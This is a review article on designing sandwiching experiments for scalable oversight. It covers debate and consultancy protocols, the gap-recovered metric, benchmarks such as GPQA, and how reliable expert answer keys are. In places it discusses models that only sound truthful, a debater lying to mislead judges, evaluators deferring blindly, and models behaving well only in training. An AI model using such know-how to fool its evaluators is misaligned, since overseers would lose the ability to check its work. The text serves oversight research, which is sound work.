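# Choosing domains and evaluators for experiments on overseeing AI systems more capable than people

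## What a sandwiching experiment is

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system reliably on tasks where it knows more, or can do more, than its supervisors. A sandwiching experiment lets researchers study that problem with existing models and ordinary participants. They choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The weaker group tries to supervise the model. The researchers then use the stronger group or a set of known answers to check whether the supervision worked.

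The problem arises from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The ratings are only as good as the raters' judgment. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagined a future model that produces a million lines of complicated code, which no human could reliably call safe or unsafe to execute (*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). Raters who cannot tell a true answer from a convincing one will reward both, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that RLHF would then train models merely to sound truthful (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*).

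*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term "scalable oversight" in an earlier sense, for goals that are impractical to check often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. The robot could settle each case by asking people whether they had lost anything, but it cannot ask about every object. Somebody in that example knows the right answer, whereas in the current meaning the supervisor does not know either, so asking more often would not help.

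### Why oversight is hard to test

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks into three groups by whether people can perform or judge them. People can demonstrate tasks in the first group themselves. They can't perform tasks in the second, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, but anyone can see whether the result is good. Scalable oversight is about the third group, which people can neither perform nor judge unaided because the answer is too hard to understand or contains a flaw too subtle to notice.

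A method for checking a model's answers can't be tested directly on questions that no human can answer. Suppose people using such a method approve 95% of the answers. That figure doesn't show how many of the approved answers are right, and finding out would require someone who could answer the questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same obstacle in research that is hard to supervise, where human approval does not indicate correctness and nobody can evaluate performance directly.

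When the first sandwiching experiments began, a second obstacle was that no AI system broadly exceeded human ability. To get around both obstacles, researchers needed a substitute task on which the AI system outmatched its supervisors but not some other people.

### Cotra's proposal

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed the sandwiching experiment. Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, observed that a model can be better than some people at some task long before it is better than everyone at everything. Her example was GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, which had been trained on so much text about symptoms and remedies that it could plausibly give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Yet a user who asked it for advice was likely to get an imitation of a random internet commenter. The model was capable of more than anyone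 could get out of it, and the people trying to close that gap might understand less about illness than the model did.

Cotra looked for what she called "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple formula defines a good answer and the training signal has to come from people. Go does not qualify, even though AlphaGo Zero plays it better than any human, because the rules determine who has won, and that signal is enough to train the system without human judgement.

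In a sandwiching experiment, experts first train a model on a task with their own demonstrations and feedback, which sets a standard. People without the expertise then try to reach the same performance by a process they can carry out themselves. Cotra gave three examples. Software engineers train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles, and people who cannot code try to match the result. Specialists in economics or physics train a model to answer long questions in their field, and people who know very little about it try to do the same. Bilingual speakers train a model to translate between English and French, and people who are fluent in one language and perhaps have only a dictionary for the other try to do as well.

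The second half of the experiment must not use the experts' knowledge. Cotra acknowledged that this makes the work much harder than necessary for anyone who just wants a useful model, since a company would hire the best overseers it could find. But the experiment represents a situation with no better overseers to hire. If the dictionary users succeeded because a bilingual speaker had written their checklist, the experiment would only show that bilingual speakers can supervise a translator, which nobody doubted. Cotra hoped that a technique that worked without expert help, in several domains and for people at several levels of ability, would probably keep working when a model surpassed the best humans. She conceded that her projects were not designed to detect a model that behaves well only during training.

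She had only guesses about how the weaker group might manage it. Models could explain technical terms or fetch and summarise papers. Many people could each take a small piece of the problem. The model could justify its answers in simpler language, and researchers could get better at training the participants and filtering out their mistakes. Later researchers turned ideas like these into oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures an evaluator follows to question, check or compare a model's outputs.

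### The design of Bowman and colleagues

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, developed Cotra's idea into a full experimental design and ran a first, simplified test of it, described in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The design has three roles.

The experts have all the knowledge and skill the task requires and judge in good faith. Their supervision represents the best anyone could provide. The model has most or all of the necessary skill but does not reliably use it when simply asked. The non-experts understand what the task is and want it done well, but they lack some knowledge or skill they would need to do it or to check the model's work. They are the evaluators, whom many papers call judges.

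Bowman and colleagues call the model "misaligned" in a narrow sense that doesn't imply hostility. They count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as further training on a moderate number of good examples, gets it to perform well. The model is misaligned on that task if it is capable but still performs poorly when a user just poses the question. The evaluators have to get the model to perform well and have good grounds for believing that it has.

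They do this in what the paper calls the inner loop. Bowman and colleagues borrow an example from Cotra in which a group with no clinical training has to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice. The group may not ask a clinician or open a medical textbook, because the ban on expert help includes anything experts have written. It might ask the model each question in many different ways and accept only answers that stay consistent, with consistent reasons. The group looks at the results, changes its approach and tries again until its members are convinced that the model is reliable. The experts take part only after this, when they review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision.

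In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight technique and run the inner loop again if the experts find that the group was wrong to be convinced. They finish by judging whether any technique of that type is good enough for the task and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how much harm the failures would do.

Researchers learn from each expert verdict in the outer loop where their technique went wrong, so some expert knowledge does shape the technique. The design allows this during development. But the goal is a technique that lets people get the inner loop right on the first attempt, without correction, because nobody will be able to give verdicts on a system that exceeds every expert. If a technique needed ten rounds of correction in medicine, there is little evidence that it meets this goal until it works on the first attempt in another domain.

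Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways for their own experiment. First, they kept the model static. Participants could chat with the model but could not retrain it or examine its internal workings, so the experiment measured what a person and a model achieved together, not how much people had improved the model. This restriction rules out many possible techniques. Bowman and colleagues still consider a success under it to be nearly as good evidence as a success under the full design, because the answers from the person and model could later serve as training data.

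The second relaxation, using answer keys in place of experts, has greater drawbacks. The participants answered multiple-choice questions from two existing test sets, one of specialised exam questions and one about short stories that they did not have time to read in full. The test sets came with reference answers, the answers that researchers count as correct when scoring the experiment. Using them saves time and money, but without experts the researchers cannot measure the best performance the model could have reached under expert supervision. Answer keys also move the experiment away from the fuzzy tasks Cotra had in mind, because they provide a simple training signal.

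In a further departure, participants saw the correct answer after each question. This encouraged them to try different ways of using the model, but it also meant they did not have to do the hardest part of oversight, which is deciding without feedback when a method is reliable enough to trust. Under these conditions, participants scored higher when chatting with the model than either they or the model did alone.

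The design fixes the order of ability among the three roles but not who or what fills them, and later experiments have filled them in other ways. Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters in place of the model and gave them a story that the judges could not read. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model draft the specification for a website that a non-expert user wanted. An expert graded the document against the user's intentions but took no part in drafting it. In their large-scale runs, one language model played the user and another did the grading.

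### Debate and consultancy

Debate, introduced by Irving and colleagues, is one of two protocols that come up constantly in this research. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and the evaluator picks one. Because each model is trying to win, it has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The evaluator does not need to know about passports beforehand or hear every argument about both places. The protocol depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

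Consultancy is the usual comparison. A single model, or a person in its place, argues for one answer, and the evaluator decides whether to accept it. In the original version by Michael and colleagues, the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which one rater faces one unreliable expert with nobody to contradict it. With this even split, an evaluator who always agrees with the consultant is right only half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, so an evaluator who always agrees is right as often as the model is. The original comparison is still used. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate against a consultancy baseline on ten scientific and technological discoveries.

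### Measuring the result

An accuracy figure means little by itself. If evaluators with a model's help answer 75% of questions correctly, whether that is a good result depends on how well they would have done without help and how well an expert would have done. Burns and colleagues faced a similar problem in experiments where a weak model supervised a strong one. They calculated what fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best performance the supervision recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matched its best performance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same score.

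For human evaluators the corresponding measure is

gap recovered = (assisted accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (expert accuracy − baseline accuracy)

Assisted accuracy is how often evaluators are right when they use the protocol. The top of the scale is the accuracy of human experts, whereas Burns and colleagues used the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct answers. The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, which could be the evaluators' unaided accuracy (how often they are right without the model's help) or the accuracy of the model alone.

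In a hypothetical experiment, unaided evaluators get 50% of the questions right, the model alone gets 70%, evaluators using the protocol get 75%, and experts get 90%.

| Baseline | Calculation | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided evaluators (50%) | (75 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 25 / 40 | 0.625 |
| Model alone (70%) | (75 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 5 / 20 | 0.25 |

The same data can mean that the protocol closed well over half of the gap or a quarter of it, depending on whether the gap is measured from the evaluators' unaided accuracy or from the model's accuracy alone. If the evaluators had ignored the protocol and copied the model's answer every time, they would have scored 70%. They would have closed half of the gap measured from their unaided accuracy, (70 − 50) / (90 − 50), without supervising anything, and none of the gap measured from the model's accuracy.

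Deference means accepting a model's answer without checking it, because the model is usually right. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an imaginary protocol in which the judge always believes the model. Because current models mostly tell the truth, this protocol would score very well on accuracy while providing no oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, want researchers to test whether protocols outperform simple deference, and the model-alone baseline does that. Unaided accuracy is still worth measuring because it shows whether the evaluators were weaker than the model, but an experiment that reports only the first row of the table leaves out the comparison that matters most for oversight.

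The formula is also very sensitive to small changes in assisted accuracy when the baseline is close to the experts' score. If the model alone scored 88% and the experts 90%, an increase of one percentage point in assisted accuracy would raise the result by 0.5.

The choice of domain and evaluators determines most of these numbers before any evaluator sees a question. The domain, meaning the subject and type of task, largely determines how accurate the experts are and whether anyone can trust the reference answers. Recruitment determines the evaluators' unaided accuracy. If the evaluators in the invented experiment had scored 80% unaided, they would have been more accurate than the model, and it would not have been a sandwiching experiment. AISI lists the design of human oversight studies among its open research problems. Much of that problem is choosing a domain and evaluators that make the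 experiment a fair model of people supervising a system more capable than any of them.

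## What makes a domain suitable

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed nine criteria for choosing the task in an oversight experiment. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, so Irving and Askell wanted people to play the evaluator and both debaters, one of whom has to lie. They aimed to find out whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and evaluator. On a badly chosen task, honesty can win or lose for reasons unrelated to the evaluator's judgement, and most of the criteria are meant to prevent that. The criteria also apply to protocols other than debate, with the model in place of the debaters.

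### Answers that researchers know and evaluators do not

To tell whether the evaluator got the answer right, researchers need a source of truth other than the debate. Every experiment therefore differs from the situation it represents, because debate is meant for questions with no other source of truth. If developers had such a source, they would train models on it directly. Given the need to check answers, Irving and Askell suggest starting with domains where the experimenters can verify answers that the evaluator cannot.

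The false answers have to be plausible. If the lying debater must defend something absurd, the honest one will win even if the evaluator is poor. When Pang and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of questions about long texts, they paid writers a bonus for questions with both a clear right answer and a plausible wrong one. Writers earned $12.50 per passage, plus $1.20 for each question that passed three tests: most checkers had to choose the writer's answer, most had to find the question answerable and unambiguous, and most people answering in a hurry had to get it wrong. Bowman and colleagues took their short-story questions from this set.

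In technical subjects, writing a convincing wrong answer takes an expert. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked scientists for deceptive solutions to graduate-level questions. The errors had to be subtle enough to fool a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the scientists changed 165 of them and accepted 33. For 19 questions, the researchers altered the answer choices, most often because the scientists could not build an adequate deceptive argument for any of the original ones.

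The debaters must also know more than the evaluator, who could otherwise answer the question without them. The exam questions in Bowman and colleagues' experiment do not meet this condition well. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data for *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that some participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Suppose a participant knows 40% of the answers and the model is right on 70% of the questions, both overall and among those the participant does not know. This strategy gives 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82% correct, which is better than either would do alone, even though the participant checks none of the model's answers. For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that people without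 specialised knowledge would find difficult.

### Arguments that are long but can be checked

If a debater can write out a complete proof of the right answer within the word limit, the evaluator only has to read it, and the opponent's objections make no difference. Irving and Askell give the example of choosing between gambles, which psychologists use to study biases about probability. One option pays $2 for certain, and the other pays $1 with a probability of 40% and $3 otherwise. A debater can show in one line that the second pays more on average (0.4 × $1 + 0.6 × $3 = $2.20), and a lying opponent has no good reply.

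At the other extreme, a debate is useless if the evaluator can't check anything. In Irving and Askell's example, two debaters disagree about a coin flip that only they have seen, and no argument can help the evaluator choose between them. The evaluator needs to be able to recognise some facts as true or look them up, but those facts must not settle the whole question. A domain where everything is easy to look up fails the requirement for long arguments.

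Irving and Askell built a small game that satisfies both. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the evaluator sees only the claims they make about it and the rectangles they mark on it. At the end, each debater may reveal a single pixel, the only part of the debate that cannot be a lie. In one game, the honest debater marked a dog's floppy ear, and the liar marked part of the same ear and called it a cat's pointed one. A complete argument would have to list a huge number of pixels and how they relate, but the honest debater can force the disagreement into smaller and smaller areas until one pixel exposes the lie. In informal play, the honest debater usually won.

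They were nevertheless wary of running a full experiment with this game, because the evaluator can easily force "tells", or signs of lying. For example, an evaluator could ask each debater to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds. The honest debater can read them off the photograph, while the liar has to invent them quickly. Tone of voice, eye contact and long pauses can also give a human liar away. An AI system might show none of these signs, so an experiment whose outcome depends on them would make oversight look easier than it is. The usual remedy is to show evaluators a finished transcript.

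### A failed debate about complexity theory

The remedy for tells caused a failure when Irving and Askell tried informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science. One debate was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly without random choices, and BPP contains those it can solve quickly with random choices and a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes are equal. The debaters could point to a small part of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to any page that answered the question. To reduce tells, they wrote the whole transcript with very little input from a layperson who was present, then showed it to several other laypeople.

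Even the layperson who had been present picked the liar, after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater did not know what the layperson was thinking and never corrected an easy but important mistake.

The subject looked suitable because the debaters knew far more than the evaluators, the definitions gave the evaluators something to check, and a false answer was plausible to anyone outside the field. But an evaluator who knows so little may misunderstand the question, and the debaters can only discover this by talking to the evaluator. The researchers limited that contact to hide the debaters' tells, which also removed the chance to clear up the misunderstanding. The wrong verdict is little evidence of whether the honest arguments were stronger, because the evaluator was judging a different question.

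In the second debate, an evaluator asked questions throughout, and other people saw the transcript afterwards. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". The liar described an algorithm that supposedly needs only about N² steps for N inputs. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater quoted the rule that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one, and argued that a step of the liar's algorithm broke it. Every evaluator identified the liar. However, this was a single debate among people at OpenAI, and nobody had proved an answer to the question, so the "true" answer was the one both debaters believed.

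### Enough data, known biases and realistic tasks

Expert debates are slow to produce. When Irving and Askell let debaters take back moves to get the best possible transcript, one debate took many hours. But an experiment needs enough questions, evaluators and debaters to distinguish a real effect from chance. Researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% need, by the standard formula, about 350 independent judgments in each condition, including each version of a protocol they want to compare.

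Suitable debaters are scarce too. A chemist who has spent a career trying to tell the truth may be bad at building a consistent false story about chemistry. Irving and Askell expect only fields like law, politics and philosophy to train people in a similar skill. If the liars are clumsy, honest debaters will win more often than they would against a capable AI system. Irving and Askell suggest counting knowledge of hobbies, sports and local customs as expertise, which brings in more debaters but makes the tasks less like the ones that matter.

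An optional criterion is that the task should test a known bias. Irving and Askell mention an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly assigned White-sounding or African American-sounding names. The name changed the chance of a reply. In a debate version, an evaluator would hear arguments for and against calling an applicant back, then decide. Nobody knows which applicants an employer ought to hire, but most people would agree that the decision should not depend on the name. Researchers could therefore measure one kind of error without knowing the right answer in each case. However, people often disagree about the truth on the subjects where they are most biased, so this criterion can conflict with the need for known answers.

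Carro, Mester and colleagues avoided this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by choosing factual subjects that people are likely to have mistaken beliefs about. For each of ten scientific and technological developments, they wrote a true and a false general position and ten pairs of more specific claims. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will more readily believe that US policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market. About half of the evaluators began with the false position, so the researchers could count how many changed from a false belief to a true one after a debate and how many changed from a true belief to a false one. The human evaluators' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it.

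The last criterion is realism, meaning that tasks should ideally resemble future uses of AI in areas such as science, mathematics and ethics. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues doubt that success will carry over from tasks that need no special expertise, or that are hard only because the researchers have withheld information. But realistic tasks tend to provide fewer questions, require more expensive experts and have less certain answers. Irving and Askell expected researchers to begin with artificial tasks and work towards realistic ones. They also suggested running many experiments, each strong on different criteria, but conceded that this could miss problems that appear only when several conditions hold at once.

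### Fuzzy tasks and tasks that resist scaling

Cotra later proposed choosing "fuzzy" tasks, for which no formula can supply an adequate training signal. This requirement excludes many domains that do well on the nine criteria. Her rule of thumb in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* is that a task is probably not fuzzy enough if a model can exceed human performance on it without human feedback or demonstrations. She thinks self-driving cars mostly fail this test, because simple measures such as distance to other cars, lane position and smoothness of acceleration are probably a good enough signal. Summarising a text, giving advice and writing a story pass it.

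Fuzziness conflicts with the need for known answers, because an answer key is itself a training signal. Most researchers imitate the lack of a training signal by hiding the key from evaluators until the end, but this still limits the experiment to questions with one right answer. Evaluators who have only practised picking the correct option out of two or four have not had to weigh advice that is good in some respects and bad in others.

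The other proposal, from AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, is to use problems that are realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems do research and development. These problems should also show flat or inverse scaling, meaning that performance stays the same or gets worse as models grow. Larger models do better on most test sets, so a domain in which experts outperform the model one year may be useless for sandwiching the next. Scores may also improve only because the model knows more, not because people supervise it better. A problem that persists as models grow will still be there when they surpass the experts, and developers cannot expect to solve it just by building a larger model.

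AISI also wants a benchmark for judging research advice, and evidence that its scores do not simply follow progress from more computing power and from training on tasks with checkable answers. Research advice is fuzzy in Cotra's sense, so such a benchmark would meet both of the later criteria, but the same fuzziness would make it hard to establish which advice was good.

### How GPQA was built

GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", is a set of science questions that David Rein and colleagues designed to be hard for capable people outside the field. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how they made it. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, each with four possible answers. Other experts, who held or were working towards doctorates in the relevant field, then answered the questions independently. If they reached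 the writer's answer, that was evidence that the question had a correct answer an expert could find.

Rein and colleagues also gave the questions to skilled people without expertise in the field. They had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Most of them still could not find the answer, which is what "Google-proof" means.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
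| Random guessing | 25% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% |
| Experts in the field | 65% |
| Experts, discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect | 74% |

Non-experts scored only nine percentage points above guessing on GPQA, which is strong evidence that the wrong answers are plausible and that an evaluator from outside the field cannot simply look up the right one. Such an evaluator could still check individual definitions and formulas, so a debater would have facts to appeal to. GPQA is also one of the few test sets with measurements for both groups that a sandwiching experiment needs, non-experts and experts.

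The experts' score is less satisfactory, because it is far from 100% and because the share of the gap recovered depends on whether the score is taken as 65% or 74%. If non-experts with a model's help reached 50%, they would have recovered (50 − 34) / (65 − 34) = 0.52 of the gap using the lower figure and (50 − 34) / (74 − 34) = 0.40 using the higher one.

To get a cleaner set, Rein and colleagues selected 198 questions that both expert validators had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had answered wrongly. In this subset, GPQA Diamond, the correct answers are more reliable than in the full set and the false ones are more plausible. But the selection also exaggerates the difference between the groups, because it favours questions that experts got right by luck or non-experts got wrong by bad luck. On the Diamond questions, new experts would probably score lower than the original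 validators and new non-experts higher than the original non-experts. Researchers who use the subset therefore need to measure both groups again. They also need a model weaker than the experts, but Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now reports a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies six Diamond questions, out of the 165 it analysed, that may show the inverse scaling AISI is looking for. Weaker models seem to answer these almost at random, while stronger models converge on the same plausible wrong answer. However, a mistake in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because stronger models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. Only an expert could tell the two cases apart. Researchers therefore have to rely more on their answer key being correct when they use problems that larger models struggle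 with.

### An open-ended domain: software requirements

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou and colleagues chose a task with no single correct answer. The model writes a requirements document for a website, which describes what the site should do, what rules it should follow and how people will use it. Two users who make the same request may want different sites, so whether a document is right depends on what the particular user wants.

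To create a reference for scoring, the researchers collected the interface components and public descriptions of existing websites. A language model turned each site's material into a requirements document, which represented the user's intentions. The researchers then created a vague request like one a non-expert might start with, such as a request to build a recipe-sharing platform. A language model broke each requirements document into a checklist, and the score was the share of items satisfied by the new document developed from the vague request. The main test used 37 cases.

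In Zhou and colleagues' protocol, a model divides the work into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user chooses from or ranks the options the model offers, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The model records the preference and revises the rest of the tree accordingly. When no decisions remain, it writes the document. The researchers compared this protocol with free conversation and with coding agents that received only the initial request.

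| Model writing the document | Request only | Free conversation | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The decision tree scored highest with all three models, but the size of its advantage varies widely. Zhou and colleagues' headline improvement of 54% is over free conversation with Gemini. Free conversation made Gemini's documents worse than using the request alone, and the decision tree's improvement over the request alone is 19%. For Claude, that improvement is less than 4%. With GPT-5, the decision tree's overall lead over free conversation is 0.167, but its lead in any of the document's five parts is at most 0.128. This is hard to reconcile with an overall score that pools the five parts. A simple average of the parts would give free conversation 0.569 and reduce the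 improvement from 33% to 18%.

These scores come from simulated users. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert because GPT-5 and Claude failed to play someone who says "don't know" or "don't care". The simulator could see the target document, so it could recognise a suitable option more easily than a person with only a rough idea of the site. In a separate check, two people answering the same questions agreed 72% of the time, and when they agreed, the simulator gave their answer 68% of the time. Three language models agreed closely when scoring the documents, but an expert might not have agreed with them.

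One real non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as the interaction went on. In one case, a site for monitoring how fast web pages load, the user answered three questions by choosing the recommended option twice and then "global coverage". The finished document got full marks for a web interface but none for a command-line tool or for access by other programs, both of which the target document included. It is unclear whether these omissions are failures of oversight. The researchers had known answers to score against because they decided what the user wanted, and these features were in the target because the professionals who built the original site had included them. A non-expert may not know that such features exist.

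Zhou and colleagues also did not have an expert supervise the model through the same process, so there is no expert score for calculating the gap recovered. They tested whether feedback from non-experts could serve as a training signal, which is the situation Cotra had in mind. Training the questioning model to get fewer "don't care" answers from the simulated user raised its score only from about 0.53 to 0.54. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 0.56.

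### Six domains compared

No domain in current use satisfies all the criteria. Questions about long stories have reliable answers and tempting wrong ones, but the model has more information than the evaluator only if the researchers hide the story from the evaluator or limit the time for reading it. Exam questions are plentiful, but an evaluator will already know some of the answers.

Law and surgery are closer to the work people might want overseen, but questions in these domains are scarce. *FindTheFlaws* contains ten legal questions and 55 surgical ones, with arguments for both answers to each. Lawyers marked 196 of the 522 sentences in the legal arguments as flawed. On another 103, only one of the three reviewers saw a problem. Researchers can use this kind of annotation to check whether an evaluator rejected an argument for the right reason, which they can't do with an answer key alone.

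For short programs, the same researchers took solutions to 648 competition problems and had a model insert subtle bugs into half of them. They used test cases to confirm that each bug was real, and kept bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice. A computer can run the tests, which makes known answers easy to get but also means that the domain is not very fuzzy. If the evaluator is allowed to run them too, a single failed test proves that the program is wrong, and no debate is necessary. Chess has an endless supply of positions in which an evaluator can follow every move without seeing where it leads. But the rules decide who has won, so Cotra's objection to Go applies to chess too.

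The table assumes evaluators with no training in the subject. It leaves out tells because they depend more on the debaters and the protocol than on the domain. It also leaves out known biases because none of the six was designed around one.

| Criterion | Long stories | Exam questions | GPQA | Law and surgery | Short programs | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known true answers | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
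| Plausible false answers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model knows more than evaluator | Only if text is hidden or time is short | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Argument too long to state in full | Yes | Rarely | Partly | Partly | Not if evaluator can run tests | Yes |
| Some checkable facts | Yes, quotations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, legal moves |
| Enough data | Yes | Yes | 448 questions | 65 questions | 648 problems | Yes |
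| Realistic task | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Fuzzy | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Flat or inverse scaling | No | No | Perhaps on a few questions | No | No | No |

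## Where the correct answers come from

In law, surgery and graduate-level science, researchers get their reference answers from experts, so an experiment can be no more reliable than the experts' judgement. Experienced professionals are far more accurate than beginners in some fields, but in others they are hardly better than anyone else, even though they are respected and confident.

### When expert opinion is good enough

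Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that two groups of researchers disagreed about experts because the experts they studied did different kinds of tasks. Researchers on decision-making had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists and thought poorly of expert judgement. Cognitive scientists had mostly studied people such as physicists and were impressed by it. Astronomers, chess masters, livestock judges and accountants turned out to be good at their work, while stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did not.

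Experts tend to do well on tasks with certain features. On these tasks, they judge stable objects or processes, not people's behaviour. The problems are fairly predictable and recur, and experts find out afterwards whether they were right. They can break a problem into parts, analyse it objectively and use decision aids. They also agree about what they are looking at, and people in their profession expect some mistakes.

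Kahneman had spent a career showing how intuition fails, and Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop skilled intuition under two conditions. First, there must be stable relationships between cues a person could notice and what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice to learn those relationships, with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could tell that a baby had an infection before the blood tests came back positive. Stock traders don't meet the first, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have changed the price.

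People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands in between, and so infected the patients he suspected.

Recruiting only confident experts is no substitute for meeting these conditions, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Job titles are not much better, since people can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists for this reason. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found the same pattern in weather forecasting, where accuracy differed much more between tasks than between forecasters.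 The expert who writes a reference answer should therefore have a track record on that kind of question.

The table applies the main features to three domains that researchers might use. The last is the domain for which AISI wants a benchmark.

| | Diagnosing common illnesses | Contract law | Research advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems recur | Yes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Facts of the case predict the outcome | Mostly | Partly | Hardly |
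| Prompt and clear feedback | Often | Rarely | Rarely, and years later |
| Objective analysis | Yes, laboratory tests | Partly, statutes and precedents | Partly, experiments |
| Problem splits into parts | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A doctor's diagnosis of a common illness is a reasonable reference answer, but the same doctor's diagnosis of a disease that few doctors ever see is much weaker, because the doctor has had no chance to learn what it looks like. Experts in contract law are more trustworthy on exam questions, which follow from settled rules, than on what a court would decide. Research advice resembles long-term political forecasting, where, as Kahneman and Klein report, Tetlock found that experts were no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. A panel of eminent scientists could agree on the best research plan and still be no more accurate than chance.

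However, the two conditions concern intuition, and an expert writing a reference answer usually has time to calculate, look things up and ask colleagues. Shanteau lists mathematicians as competent experts, even though a hard problem may be unlike anything they have seen, because they can check each step of a solution. When experts can analyze a problem objectively in this way, years of feedback matter less.

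Individual experts also judge inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using personality tests. Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the same rules every time. Researchers can remove much of this noise by collecting several independent verdicts on each question, but this doesn't correct mistakes that all the experts share.

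### When the model passes the experts

Experts can supply the correct answers only while they are better than the model. On GPQA, they were better for about a year. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model scored 39% when the test set came out in 2023 and 87.7% by December 2024.

| Who answered | Accuracy on GPQA |
|---|---|
| Best model, late 2023 | 39% |
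| Experts, 2023 | 65%, or 74% discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards |
| o3, December 2024 | 87.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | 96.3% |

The experts answered the full set, while the newest model score is for the Diamond subset, so the exact difference between them means little. But the model clearly scores higher, and an ordinary specialist can no longer say whether its answer is right.

Doubts about the answer key also limit what the score can show. Recchia and colleagues had specialists review the 198 Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws*, and excluded seven (3.5%) because the specialists disagreed with the question writers. GPT-6 Astra's answers differ from the key on 3.7%. These may not be the same questions, but at this level an answer marked wrong could reflect an error by the model or an error in the key, and the score doesn't show which.

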